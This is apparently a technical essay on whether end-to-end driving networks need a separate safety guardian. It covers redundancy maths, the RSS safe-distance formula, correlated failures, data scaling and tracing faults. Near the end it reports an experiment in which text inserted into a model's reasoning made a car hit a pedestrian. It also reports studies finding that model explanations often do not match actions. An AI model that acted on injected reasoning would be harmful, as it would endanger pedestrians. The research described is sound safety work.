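Each of these cases requires two parts to fail. The parts fail independently, so each case has a probability of at most ε², and the whole system fails with a probability of at most 3ε². If every part fails with a probability of exactly ε, the system fails with a probability of 3ε² − 2ε³, the same as for a two-out-of-three vote.

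In the last case, the guardian creates the danger. The network might correctly plan to stop behind the lorry, and the guardian might then reject that plan and hand over to a fallback that has not detected the oncoming car. The proof also assumes that the switch between the two paths works and that the guardian acts while the fallback still has room to manoeuvre.

If ε is 1 in 10,000, the whole system fails at most 3 times in 100 million hours, well below one failure in 10 million hours. The company can show that each part is good enough with about 41,000 hours without a failure. This is more than the 30,000 hours given by the 3/λ rule because all three results must hold together with 95% confidence. The fleet of 1,000 robotaxis that needed eight years to test a single network could drive 41,000 hours in about four days.

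Werling and colleagues give an example with invented numbers, in which three sensors miss a pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times in 1,000 encounters. If the sensors' errors are independent, the estimated chance that at least two of them miss the same pedestrian is about 1.1 in 100,000. Getting the same estimate by testing the whole car would require about 100,000 encounters without a miss, 100 times as many.

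The parts don't have to be equally reliable, but a guardian can't make up for a very poor primary. If the primary outputs a bad path once in 10,000 hours and the target is one failure in 10 million hours, the guardian and fallback must together handle all but one in 1,000 of those bad paths. If the primary outputs one every 10 hours, which was Mobileye's estimate for Tesla's software in early 2024, they must handle all but one in a million.

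An end-to-end network could still be one of the redundant components. Mobileye's system includes a network output that gives control commands directly, and Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz consider this acceptable for such a component, which can have a low MTBF.

### The safe distance as an example of a check

RSS provides one of the simplest things a guardian can check, which is the distance to the vehicle ahead. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define the smallest safe distance as

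d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

Here v is the car's speed and u is the speed of the vehicle ahead. The car takes a time t to respond, during which it may accelerate at a rate of up to a, and then brakes at a rate of at least b. The vehicle ahead brakes at a rate of at most B. The first three terms add up to the farthest the car could travel before it stops, and the last term is the distance the vehicle ahead covers while braking. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

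The proof assumes that B is larger than b, meaning the vehicle ahead can brake harder than the car is required to. The gap is then smallest either at the start or when both have stopped, and a starting distance greater than d leaves some space in both cases. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show by induction that a car never hits the vehicle ahead if it always responds this way when the gap becomes too small. This result assumes that the vehicle ahead does not reverse or brake harder than B.

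In the lorry example, the car is driving at 50 km/h towards a stationary lorry. With a response time of half a second, an acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking of 3 m/s², the safe distance is about 44 metres, so the car has room to stop when the lorry is 60 metres away. If the lorry were also driving at 50 km/h and could brake at 8 m/s², 32 metres would be enough.

For two vehicles driving toward each other, the formula adds their stopping distances. With the same values, the safe distance is about 88 metres. If the oncoming car is 110 metres away when the self-driving car pulls out, the gap falls below 88 metres in less than a second, while the self-driving car is still in the wrong lane. A guardian that checks the whole path against the formula would therefore reject it.

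The values in the formula are a compromise. If B were infinite, the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, and it couldn't drive in normal traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose reasonable values. The formula also depends on correct measurements. If the guardian's sensors measure the stopped lorry's speed as 50 km/h, the guardian will accept a distance of 32 metres when the car needs 44.

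### What happens when failures are shared

Now suppose that 1% of failures have a common cause that affects all three parts at once. With ε at 1 in 10,000 per hour, these occur once in a million hours. Independent failures that happen to coincide add only 3 in 100 million per hour, so the whole system fails about once in a million hours. That is more than 30 times the rate with full independence and ten times the target. If each pair of parts had its own 1% of shared failures, the rate could be three times as high.

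This system would still be about 100 times better than its primary alone, so the guardian is well worth having. Reaching one failure in 10 million hours is much harder. That target allows 10 failures in 100 million hours, and chance coincidences account for 3 of them, which leaves 7 for shared failures. At most 0.07% of each part's failures, or about one in 1,400, can therefore be shared.

This calculation counts two failures in the same hour as coinciding, although a real failure may last only seconds. If the failures had to occur in the same minute, chance coincidences would be 60 times rarer. But shared failures would be just as common, so the permitted fraction would rise only to about 0.1%.

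To show by test driving that shared failures occur fewer than 7 times in 100 million hours, the company would need to drive about 43 million hours without a shared failure, which is more than the 30 million hours needed to test the whole car directly. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) reached much the same conclusion in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*. They showed that two systems, each with a small failure probability p, fail together with a probability of about rp + p², where r is the correlation between their failures. The full benefit of a second system requires r to be about as small as p, and proving that takes roughly as much data as testing the combined system.

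In Mobileye's 2017 paper, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow for some dependence between subsystems. They assume that any two fail together at most c times as often as they would by chance, which makes the bound for a two-out-of-three vote 3cε² instead of 3ε², where ε is each subsystem's failure rate. They calculate that testing each subsystem separately would take on the order of 100,000 examples rather than a billion. This works if c is close to 1. But if two subsystems that each fail once in 10,000 hours share 1% of their failures, c is about 100. To meet the target of one failure in 10 million hours, c can be at most about 3.3.

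A company therefore has to support its claim of independence with something other than ordinary test driving. It could collect failures faster by recreating hard situations on a test track or replaying recordings of them. If it collected about 4,300 failures and none were shared, that would show that the shared fraction is below 0.07%. This would be far cheaper than driving 43 million hours, but the failures would have to be representative of those that happen on the road, including kinds nobody has anticipated.

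Retraining the primary also weakens the evidence. Even if the guardian stays the same, a new version of the primary may fail in new situations, and the guardian may get some of those wrong too.

### How often separate systems fail together

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the classic experiment on whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from the same specification, and Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million test cases. Most versions failed in fewer than one case in 1,000. However, two or more versions failed together in 1,255 cases, far more than would be expected if they failed independently. Different programmers had made mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem.

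Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published a mathematical explanation for this a year earlier. Some inputs are harder than others for any program. Let θ be the chance that a newly written program fails on a particular input, and let p be the average of θ over all inputs. The chance that two separately written programs both fail is then the average of θ², which equals p² plus the variance of θ. This is larger than p² unless every input is equally hard.

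For example, suppose the sun is low during 1% of driving hours, and each part of a driving system fails in one in 100 of those hours and never at other times. Each part still averages one failure in 10,000 hours. In a low-sun hour, two given parts both fail with a probability of 1 in 10,000, so over all driving they fail together once in a million hours. That is 100 times as often as if their failures were independent across all hours, even though the parts share no bug and their failures within low-sun hours are independent.

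In 1989, Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to programs developed by different methods, which may tend to fail on different inputs. The variance then becomes a covariance, which can be negative. If low sun affects the camera and metal objects affect the radar, and the two conditions never occur together, the systems fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. A well-chosen guardian could therefore achieve this in theory, but the theory gives no reason to expect it from two networks that use the same camera.

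Gottschalk and colleagues measured the correlation by training pairs of small neural networks to recognise handwritten letters or objects in photographs. When both networks had the same training data, the correlation between their errors was above 0.7. With separate training data, it fell to about 0.58 for the letters and 0.65 for the photographs. Using different network designs made almost no difference. At a correlation of 0.6, adding a second system that also fails once in 10,000 hours would only raise the MTBF to about 17,000 hours.

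They also tried training the networks to make different errors, which lowered the correlation below 0.3 but reduced accuracy on the letters from 91% to about 72%. Giving each network a different view of the same three-dimensional digit worked better, with an average correlation of about 0.25. Based on these results, they expected redundancy to reduce the required test data by at most a factor of ten.

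The networks got roughly 10% to 30% of the answers wrong on these simple tasks, and Gottschalk and colleagues warn that the results don't carry over directly to camera, radar and lidar. Nobody can infer from these results how correlated the failures would be between driving systems that fail once in 10,000 hours. But the results do show that separate training data and separate designs are not enough to make errors independent.

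They sorted the images by how certain the networks were, to see whether errors became independent among images of similar difficulty. The errors did not, and on the images where the networks were most certain, they coincided almost perfectly. Some of those images may have been mislabeled, so that any good network would be marked wrong on them. If the pattern is real, though, a guardian would be least useful when the primary is confidently wrong.

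*Detecting Multi-Sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (2021) tested Openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that people use, and found dangerous errors in how it combined data from its sensors. None of these errors triggered Openpilot's collision warning, which serves as a safety guard. A warning that used the same combined data as the driving system would fail in this way.

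### Mobileye's case for separate sensors

Mobileye separates the systems by sensor. In Mobileye's *When it comes to AV safety experience counts*, published a week after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018, Shashua argued that real redundancy needs independent sources of information. He thought that fusing the sensors makes the ride more comfortable but is bad for safety.

The 2017 paper gives physical reasons to expect different sensors to make different errors. Radar works well in bad weather but can make errors around metal objects, while a camera has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but cameras tend to miss objects, while lidar tends to detect ones that aren't there. These are good reasons to expect a much lower correlation between the errors of different sensors than between those of two camera networks, but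 they don't show that it is below 0.07%.

Mobileye divides its perception into a camera-only subsystem and a subsystem that uses radar and lidar. It multiplies their chances of missing an object to get the chance that both miss it, and tests each subsystem separately against a much lower target for mean time between failures than the combined system must meet. The multiplication requires the subsystems to be independent or very nearly so, but Mobileye claims only that dividing the sensors increases independence.

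According to Mobileye's *AV safety demands true redundancy*, the company ran two test fleets, one with only cameras and the other with only radar and lidar. This is good evidence that each subsystem can drive by itself, and Mobileye can use each fleet to measure how often that subsystem fails. But it can't use them to measure how often both subsystems would fail together, because the two fleets don't encounter the same situation at the same moment. For that, Mobileye needs recordings from cars that carry all the sensors.

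It also matters which sensors share a weakness. Werling and colleagues report that radar and lidar systems can both miss stationary objects because their algorithms cannot always distinguish them from the background. In Mobileye's braking example, the radar is the guardian and the lidar is the fallback. If the camera detects the stopped lorry but the other two miss it, the guardian rejects the camera's decision to brake, and the car follows the lidar and drives on. A majority vote would have the same result. If radar and lidar are in one subsystem, their shared weakness matters less as long as the car brakes when either subsystem detects an obstacle, but that rule produces more false alarms. Mobileye has developed an imaging radar that, according to Driving Vision News, can pick out stationary vehicles under a bridge.

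Other common causes are unrelated to sensor type. Two networks can learn the same mistake from the same mislabelled data, or two teams can misunderstand a requirement in the same way. *The Safety Shell* (2023), a paper on architectures for automated driving, warns that in one earlier design, the developers of the main perception system and the safety system could intertwine their work. BMW's approach is to train the three channels on independent datasets and to analyse the training tools for errors that could affect all of them.

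BMW also tries to measure the remaining dependence between the channels. Its engineers list dangerous scenarios, such as a vehicle partly blocking the lane, and estimate how well each channel performs in each one, using track tests when a scenario is too rare on the road. Their model also includes causes that affect several parts of the car, such as rain, which shortens the distance at which the sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the car's stopping distance. This method is a much better basis for a safety case than assuming independence, but it covers only the causes the engineers have identified. The method also suits a car that drives only in motorway traffic jams better than one that has to handle every road in a city, where the list of scenarios would be far longer.

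## Whether one network can learn rare situations: learning theory and experiments

Without a guardian, the network has to handle nearly every rare situation correctly, including ones no engineer has listed. Tesla and Wayve expect it to learn to do this from enough varied driving. Mobileye gives several reasons to doubt this, but most are objections to one training method, having the network copy human drivers.

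### Bias, variance and a tractor at the roadside

In learning theory, a trained system's error has two parts. Bias is the error that even the best system of the chosen design would make, because the design can't capture everything that matters. Variance is the error from fitting the training examples too closely, which makes the system do worse on new ones. Restricting the design usually lowers variance but raises bias.

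Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz apply this to driving. A compound system passes everything through a "sensing state", a list of the road users, lanes and obstacles around the car. The planner can't use anything missing from the list, which introduces some bias. A pure network has no such restriction, but it can fit the same data in far more ways and needs far more data to find the right one. They claim that each subsystem of a compound design needs exponentially less data than a single network would.

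They concede that a pure network also has some bias, because it has to fit on the car's computer, and they cite Waymo as evidence that an engineered system can have a small enough bias. Waymo is now a weaker example for them, because it trains its driving model end to end and lets the model learn how to describe each object. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, says nobody can simply list the variables that make a good driver, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

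The word "exponentially" comes from a proof in Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (2016). Like the argument for redundant sensors, the proof multiplies the probabilities of nearly independent errors. If three errors each have a probability of one in a million, they coincide with a probability of about 1.3 in a billion billion, and engineers can bound each error's probability with a few million examples. This takes far fewer examples than bounding the combined probability directly, but it works only if the errors are nearly independent.

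Their example of a rare farm vehicle is more persuasive. Such a vehicle appears at the roadside much more often than directly in front of the car. A network trained only on a human driver's steering and braking learns almost nothing from a tractor at the roadside, because the driver doesn't react to it. If the network also has to mark every vehicle it detects, it learns something from each tractor.

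This is an argument for adding outputs to the network, and Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz accept that a network with these outputs is still technically end-to-end. They guessed that Tesla had bought 2,000 lidars to train them. Ashok Elluswamy (2026), the head of Tesla's AI team, said in the conference talk *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* that the company's network can also output vehicles, traffic lights, road boundaries and a 3D reconstruction of the scene.

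Recent theory supports the value of such outputs, though it is not about driving. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) deals with models that reach an answer through a series of steps. If the training data show every step, the number of examples needed doesn't depend on how many steps there are. The number can grow in proportion to the number of steps if the data show only the final answer, which is a large difference but not an exponential one.

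### Copying common mistakes

A network trained by imitation learns to output the path a human driver would most likely take. This goes wrong when most drivers do the wrong thing. At a stop sign, for example, most slow down but keep rolling. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz call the rolling stop "common & incorrect" and the full stop "rare & correct", and point out that imitation favours the rolling stop. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because the network only learns to copy the average driver more accurately.

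Tesla dealt with this by removing rolling stops from its training data. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz reply that this only moves the hand-written rules from the car's software to the software that selects the data, where bugs may be harder to find. That is a fair objection to the claim that end-to-end systems need no hand-written code. But Tesla's fix also shows that a company can correct a known bad behavior without a guardian.

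The other remedy is reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions, usually in a simulator, and gets a score for the result. A full stop can then score higher than a rolling stop, even if few drivers make full stops. Mobileye notes in its own slides that developers of language models use human ratings in this way to separate correct answers from common ones.

Reinforcement learning is awkward for Tesla because whoever designs the score has to write down some human values, and Elluswamy's main argument for learning from people is that their values are too hard to write down. A company can partly avoid this problem by scoring only clear outcomes, such as collisions, and leaving matters of judgement to imitation.

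### Three sensors in one network

Mobileye's most technical argument is a theorem that a network trained on several sensors at once may fall into "shortcut learning", where it learns to use the easy sensors and neglects the hard one. The proof uses a toy model with a yes-or-no answer y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability.

- The radar reading x₁ and the lidar reading x₂ each equal y, except that each has the wrong sign with a small probability ε.
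- The camera supplies three numbers. Two of them, x₄ and x₅, are coin flips. The third, x₃, is such that the product x₃x₄x₅ equals y, again except with probability ε.
- The three sensors make their errors independently.

Any one or two of the camera's numbers are pure noise, and only the product of all three contains information about y. This represents how much harder a camera image is to interpret than a distance measurement.

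If engineers train a small network for each of the three sensors and take the majority output, the error is about 3ε², as for any two-out-of-three vote. If ε is one in 1,000, the error is about 3 in a million.

A single network trained on all five numbers soon learns to use the radar and lidar. When those two disagree, it can only guess, so its error is exactly ε. It then gets nearly all of its training examples right without the camera, and can learn more only from the roughly 2 in 1,000 in which the radar or lidar is wrong. If learning to use the camera alone takes a time T, joint training stays at an error of ε for about T/ε, which turns a day's training into nearly three years.

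So the theorem describes a delay, although a delay that long may be as bad as a permanent limit. The delay arises because training scores only the final answer. The theorem doesn't rule out adding an output for each sensor within the same network and scoring it separately, which would let the camera part learn from every example. The vote in the theorem also requires independent errors.

The theorem is also an odd argument to use against Tesla, whose cars have only cameras. It fits Waymo better, since Waymo trains one model on cameras, radar and lidar. According to Axios, Waymo found that visibility was far better with all three than when it left any out. Joint training evidently makes some use of each sensor, but the finding doesn't show whether separate training would have done better.

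Something similar could happen within a single camera image, where some cues are easier to learn than others. Tesla's Elluswamy worries about this. By his rough count, the network takes in two billion tokens (small pieces of data) covering the last 30 seconds and has to output two, one for steering and one for acceleration. With so much input, it could learn to brake because tree branches are shaking, which is Mobileye's variance problem.

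### A thousand corner cases

Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz also estimated how long a company would need to remove a network's rare failures. In their example, the network fails once in a million hours and the target is once in 10 million. All the failures come from 1,000 "corner cases", each occurring once in a billion hours. A million cars each drive an hour a day. When a corner case occurs, the driver intervenes, the car sends in a recording, and the company retrains the network so that this case never causes a failure again and no new corner cases appear.

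The company has to fix 900 of the 1,000 cases. At first the fleet encounters one a day. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz concluded that fixing them would take around three years.

However, the fleet encounters unfixed cases less often as more are fixed. With 500 left, one comes up every two days, and with 100 left, every ten days. When k cases remain, the next takes 1000/k days on average to appear. Summing this from k = 1,000 down to k = 101 gives about 2,300 days, or more than six years, so the estimate was too optimistic even under the example's assumptions. A fleet ten times larger would need about 230 days.

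The answer depends even more on the shape of the long tail. In each row of this table, the network initially fails once in a million hours.

| Corner cases | How often each occurs | A million cars | Ten million cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Once in 100 million hours | 230 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 | Once in a billion hours | 2,300 days | 230 days |
| 10,000 | Once in 10 billion hours | 63 years | 2,300 days |

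A company could measure its failure rate within weeks, but it would have to watch the rate fall to learn which row it was in. A million cars would take about 70 days to halve the number of failures if there were 100 corner cases, and 19 years if there were 10,000. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz say that nobody knows how the tail is structured and that the truth could be better or worse than their example.

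Suppose the frequency of the kth most common situation is proportional to 1/k^α, and the network handles a situation once it has come up in training. The remaining error then falls as D^(−(α−1)/α), where D is the amount of training data. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) derives the exponent (α−1)/α for neural networks in general and compares it with experiments. For α = 2.1, the predicted value is 0.52 and the measured value is 0.55. For α = 1.3, they are 0.23 and 0.24.

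With the predicted exponents, a tenfold reduction in error takes about 80 times as much data in the first case and 21,000 times as much in the second. The next tenfold reduction multiplies the data by the same factor again, whereas in Mobileye's example it would take only about 2,300 more days. If driving has a tail of this kind, Mobileye's example understates the data needed, which favors its opponents.

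Tesla's fleet is larger than the one in the example. Elluswamy said in an earlier version of his talk that it does about 500 years of driving a day, or 4.4 million hours. At that rate, fixing 900 of the 1,000 cases would take around 530 days. But people do much of that driving themselves, so a recording may show the rare situation without showing how the network would have failed in it. Tesla also collects only part of this driving. It searches for unusual scenes, such as a fire engine crossing the road, and has to recognise them as useful.

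The company may also need more than one recording to fix a case. If it needed ten recordings of each case, the million cars would take about 14,000 days to collect them. But retraining on one case may fix many related ones, which would greatly shorten the work, and Tesla and Wayve are relying on this.

### A puddle in Texas, a road in Tokyo

Elluswamy's best-known example is a large puddle in the car's lane, which the car can avoid only by entering the oncoming lane. A programmer could write one rule against entering the oncoming lane and another against driving through puddles, but would have to decide which takes priority. The right priority depends on the size of the puddle, whether anyone is coming and how far ahead the car can see, since an oncoming car may be out of sight. Teslarati quotes an earlier post in which he wrote that self-driving cars are "constantly subject to mini-trolley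 problems".

He also argues that the interfaces between modules lose information. In one of his clips, a Tesla waits for some chickens to cross the road, including a straggler. In another, it backs up and drives around some geese that are standing still. The two cases differ in how the birds move their legs, a detail that a sensing module would probably not pass on. In a third clip, the car ahead starts to skid towards a barrier, and the Tesla brakes before the crash, while the other car is still moving out of its way. A check based only on distances might not have reacted by then.

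These are good arguments against writing the whole driver by hand, and Waymo largely agrees with them. It found that its many specialised modules became unmaintainable and now prefers a few large models that learn from data what is relevant.

The examples are much weaker evidence that a network needs no guardian. At the puddle, the network can weigh getting wet against changing lanes, and the guardian only has to check that the oncoming lane is clear for long enough, as with the stopped lorry. A guardian would get in the way if its rules were as crude as "never cross the centre line", but they don't have to be.

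The best evidence that one network can handle unfamiliar situations is how well it drives in new places. Elluswamy says that Tesla's first release in China was trained without Chinese driving data. His clips show the car reversing a long way along a mountain road until an oncoming car can get past. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, says that Wayve first drove in Tokyo, in a Nissan vehicle that was also new to it, only four months before it took journalists for rides there.

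A network that can do this is doing more than looking up situations it has seen before, so it is probably too pessimistic to assume that corner cases must be fixed one at a time. But selected clips and press drives don't establish a failure rate, because a network that needed intervention every 100 hours could have produced all of them.

Kendall doesn't think data will be enough either. He said Wayve "can’t just pump more data in and hope that hallucinations go away" and needs a learned architecture that is safe by design. He is sceptical of combining a learned system with a rule-based one, which he thinks often gives the worst of both. Even so, Understanding AI noticed a "safety expert sub-system" in Wayve's diagram of its design but couldn't find out what it does.

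### What happened when researchers added data

Several groups have measured how driving networks improve with more data, using two kinds of test. In an open-loop test, the network proposes a path for a recorded scene, and the researchers measure how far that path is from the one the human driver took. In a closed-loop test, the network drives in a simulator, where its mistakes affect the situations it faces next.

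Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a small camera-only network at NVIDIA on 16 to 8,192 hours of driving. In the open-loop test, doubling the data from 4,096 to 8,192 hours reduced the error in the car's position after three seconds by less than 3%, from 0.94 to 0.91 metres. They estimated that cutting the error by a further 1% would take 4,000 more hours, 3% would take 29,000 and 5% would take 273,000.

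A fleet of a million cars, each driving an hour a day, would collect those 273,000 hours in less than seven hours. The fitted curve is more worrying, because it levels off at a little over half the error that the network had after 16 hours of data. A larger network reached the same accuracy as the smaller one with 63% less data, so the network's size was part of the problem.

In a simulator, the distance the network drove on two quiet motorway routes before leaving the road increased with training data up to 256 hours, then stayed at about a kilometre. Naumann and colleagues attribute this partly to a well-known weakness of imitation. A small error moves the car slightly off its line, where human drivers seldom are, so the network has few examples of how to recover and makes a larger error. The simulated images also differ from real ones, although adjusting for that during training didn't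 help.

*Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used 4 million examples, about 30,000 hours of driving. Much of the work took place at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. Open-loop error fell in proportion to the number of examples raised to the power of −0.188, so halving it takes about 40 times as much data. In the simulator, safety and comfort scores rose quickly, then slowed somewhere between 200,000 and 700,000 examples. Compliance with traffic rules improved unsteadily. The researchers think this is because imitation never trains the network on the rules directly, which supports Mobileye's point about rolling stops.

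Choosing the right data worked much better. Zheng and colleagues doubled the training examples for each of two types of lane change that the network handled badly, while keeping the total number of examples the same. The error in those situations fell by 10% to 17%, and by 23% to 33% with four times as many examples. These gains took only hundreds or thousands of extra examples. The result is good evidence for Tesla's practice of searching its fleet for unusual scenes, but only for situations already known to be a problem.

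The most encouraging results for scaling come from Waymo. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models on 447,000 hours of human driving. As they used more computing power for training, failures in closed-loop simulation kept falling, along a fitted power law that levels off above zero. They counted a failure when the car caused a collision or got much further or less far along its route than the human driver had, so the test mostly measured how closely the car matched human driving.

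These models took in lists of objects and lanes instead of images, so they were not end-to-end. Baniodeh and colleagues found a similar floor in the prediction error and suspect that details lost between perception and planning contribute to it. If they are right, this would support Elluswamy's argument about interfaces.

If imitating human drivers is the problem, training without it should help. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, trained a network in a simple simulated world of moving boxes, where copies of the network drove all the cars. A "teacher" trained by reinforcement learning, with full knowledge of the scene, gave the network an action to take in whatever situations it got into. The researchers then adapted only the network's perception to real images, so it never copied a human driver's path.

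In a photorealistic simulator, it got an average driving score of 38.5, compared with 35.7 for the same design trained on human paths. More self-play kept improving the results. But the gain came almost entirely from scenes of medium difficulty, where the score rose from 35 to 52. In the most extreme scenes the score fell from 33 to 22, so the method does not yet solve the problem of rare situations. Both versions completed only about half of the average route, and all these research networks are far from what Tesla or Wayve puts on the road.

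### What a guardian would change

The theory and the experiments strongly suggest that copying human paths is not enough, however much data a company has, but they don't show that a network needs a guardian. Extra outputs, reinforcement learning and better-chosen data, all of which Tesla says it uses, each address the problems Mobileye identifies and still leave the car with a single network.

In the long tail, by contrast, a guardian can help with corner cases that nobody has found. If a guardian and a fallback safely handled nine in ten of the 1,000 cases in Mobileye's example, the car would go from one failure in a million hours to one in 10 million on the day they were installed. Retraining the network took 2.3 billion hours of driving to achieve the same improvement.

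A guardian might not be able to handle nine in ten, because situations that are rare in the main network's training data are likely to be rare in the data for the guardian's detectors too. Both may fail, for example, on a kind of tractor that neither has seen.

Each Tesla has two chips with copies of its networks, which cross-check each other, and Elluswamy says that one can take over if the other breaks down. This protects the car from a hardware fault, but both copies would make the same mistake in a corner case that the network has learned wrongly.

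## Tracing and repairing faults inside a single network

When a network has learned something wrong, its engineers have to find the cause, change the network, and check that the change worked and did no damage elsewhere. Modular systems make the cause easier to find, because engineers can read what each module passed to the next. They help less with making and checking the change, especially when the modules are themselves neural networks.

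### A missed pedestrian in two designs

Suppose a self-driving car fails to brake for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van at dusk. If the car uses a modular system, engineers search the log of the last few seconds for the point where the system lost track of her.

| What the log shows | Where the fault probably is |
|---|---|
| The pedestrian is missing from the list of objects | Detection |
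| She is on the list, but with a forecast that she will stay at the kerb | Prediction |
| The forecast has her crossing, but the path runs through her | Planning |
| The path stops short of her, but the car doesn't | Control or brakes |

Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, count the ability to trace and repair faults as the main advantage of modular designs.

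The log of a pure end-to-end network contains the camera images, the path and a huge number of intermediate values, but engineers can't look up whether the network detected the pedestrian at any stage. They can compute a saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that most affected the output. If the map is blank where she stood, the network probably ignored her. Otherwise, they still don't know whether the network treated her as a pedestrian or as part of the van.

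The modular log has limits too. If the pedestrian is missing from the list, the engineers know that the detector failed but not why, because the detector is also a neural network. The cause could be the dusk, her dark coat or the edge of the van. They have much the same problem as the engineers of the pure network, but their network is smaller and they can write down its correct output.

### Fault tables and fault trees

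Safety engineers also look for faults before anything goes wrong, and two methods are standard. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts. For each part, the engineers list the ways it could fail and score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. They multiply the three scores and address the failures with the highest products first.

Fault tree analysis (FTA) starts from an unwanted event, such as hitting a pedestrian, and works back through its possible causes. For a modular car, the four faults in the table would be separate branches, each enough to cause the crash. A guardian adds a condition above them, since the car then hits the pedestrian only if the guardian also fails. A pure network is a single box in the tree, and its failure rate is what the engineers were trying to work out.

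*HySAFE-AI* (Pitale, Frtunikj and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons why both methods are poorly suited to end-to-end networks. The methods assume that a part either works or has failed, but a network's internal numbers can be wrong to varying degrees. They also assume a traceable chain of cause and effect, which engineers can't find among millions of interacting parameters. Finally, they assume stable behaviour, but a network's behaviour depends on its recent inputs and the driving conditions.

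The NVIDIA team divided the network into named parts. They combined two published models, one of them Wayve's GAIA-2, into a reference design and listed eight ways in which its parts or training data could fail. For example, engineers round off a network's numbers so that it can run on a car's computer, which could make it detect pedestrians who aren't there. The team scored that fault 9 for severity, 7 for frequency and 4 for difficulty of detection, and multiplied the scores to get 252. Adding a monitor for uncertain outputs cut the detection score to 1 and the product to 63.

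These scores are expert judgements, and the team didn't test whether such a monitor would detect the fault. All eight of their improvements come from the detection score alone. This makes little sense where the remedy is a different way of training the network, which should make the fault rarer but no easier to detect. The table is a useful checklist, but not evidence about how often a real network fails.

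When Pitale and colleagues applied fault analysis to an end-to-end design, they ended up with something very close to a guardian. They added a monitor for unfamiliar situations, an evaluator that rejects paths that break physical or safety rules, and an arbitrator that selects a path that passes both checks. In their fault tree, faults that could each have caused a crash alone now do so only in combination with a second fault.

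### Object lists and written reasons

Some networks output lists of objects and lanes alongside the path, which restores part of the log a modular system would provide. Agarwal expects such outputs to make it clearer which component is at fault, but gives no measurements. If a pedestrian never appears on the object list, the network probably failed to detect her, but this isn't certain because the path doesn't have to depend on the list.

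Vision-language-action models, such as Wayve's LINGO-2 and NVIDIA's Alpamayo, also output their reasoning in words, for example "slow down for the pedestrian ahead". These statements would be an excellent fault record if they gave the real reason for the car's path. Researchers have tested whether they do in several models, most often the Alpamayo family, whose weights are public.

In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) checked 150 of Alpamayo 1.5's explanations by hand and judged 50 unreliable. Of those, 43 relied on something the camera images didn't support, such as a "lead vehicle" that was really in the next lane. Another 26 explanations were reliable but didn't match the path that came with them. Yu and colleagues chose their scenes for variety, so these are not the rates to expect in ordinary driving.

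*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) examined scenes where the model's explanation mentioned going left or right. Alpamayo 1.5's path ended on the side mentioned in only 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. The path of AutoVLA, a research model, did so in 187 of 202. The measure may understate how often Alpamayo's path matches its explanation, because a car that moves slightly left within its lane on a right-hand bend still ends up to the right. Yu and colleagues found that automatic checks were more accurate when they compared the path with the lane instead of using raw coordinates.

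An explanation can match the path without having influenced it. Researchers test for this by replacing the explanation while keeping the images the same. At Uber, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran this test on a model called ORION in *VLADriveBench*, starting with one of ORION's own explanations that made it slow down. Shuffling the words had the same effect, and repeating the single word "depicts" had almost twice the effect, so the text influenced the path, but not through its meaning.

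Alpamayo 1.5 does respond to the meaning of its reasoning. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted reasoning about a car ahead on an empty road, it covered 20 metres less in about six seconds. When Manalu and colleagues rewrote the decision in its explanations, its path changed 19% as much as it did when they blanked out the cameras. That was the largest effect of any rewording in the four models they tested. The two results are compatible if the words have some influence and the images have much more. The Uber team tested Alpamayo in a simulator that looks different from its training data, which probably weakened the influence of the images, so they treat their effect sizes as upper limits.

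Reasoning that influences the path can also cause a crash. Nguyen and colleagues tested a car that normally stopped for a pedestrian near the kerb. When they used inserted text to tell the model that the road was clear and it should accelerate, the car hit the pedestrian in all four trials. The inserted text made no difference when the obstacle was instead a stopped car filling the lane. ORION is less exposed to such errors, but its explanations are correspondingly less useful for finding faults.

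A model's explanations could fit both the scene and the path even if it computed the path in some other way, as Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*. They compared two versions of Alpamayo on 200 samples and found that further training often improved the path even where the explanation stayed the same or got worse. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) found no correlation between how well models answered questions about causes on the road and how accurate their paths were, but with only 13 models they could have missed a moderate correlation.

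Written reasoning is also slow to generate, so some developers are moving the reasoning into the network's internal numbers. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) warns that this makes it harder to verify.

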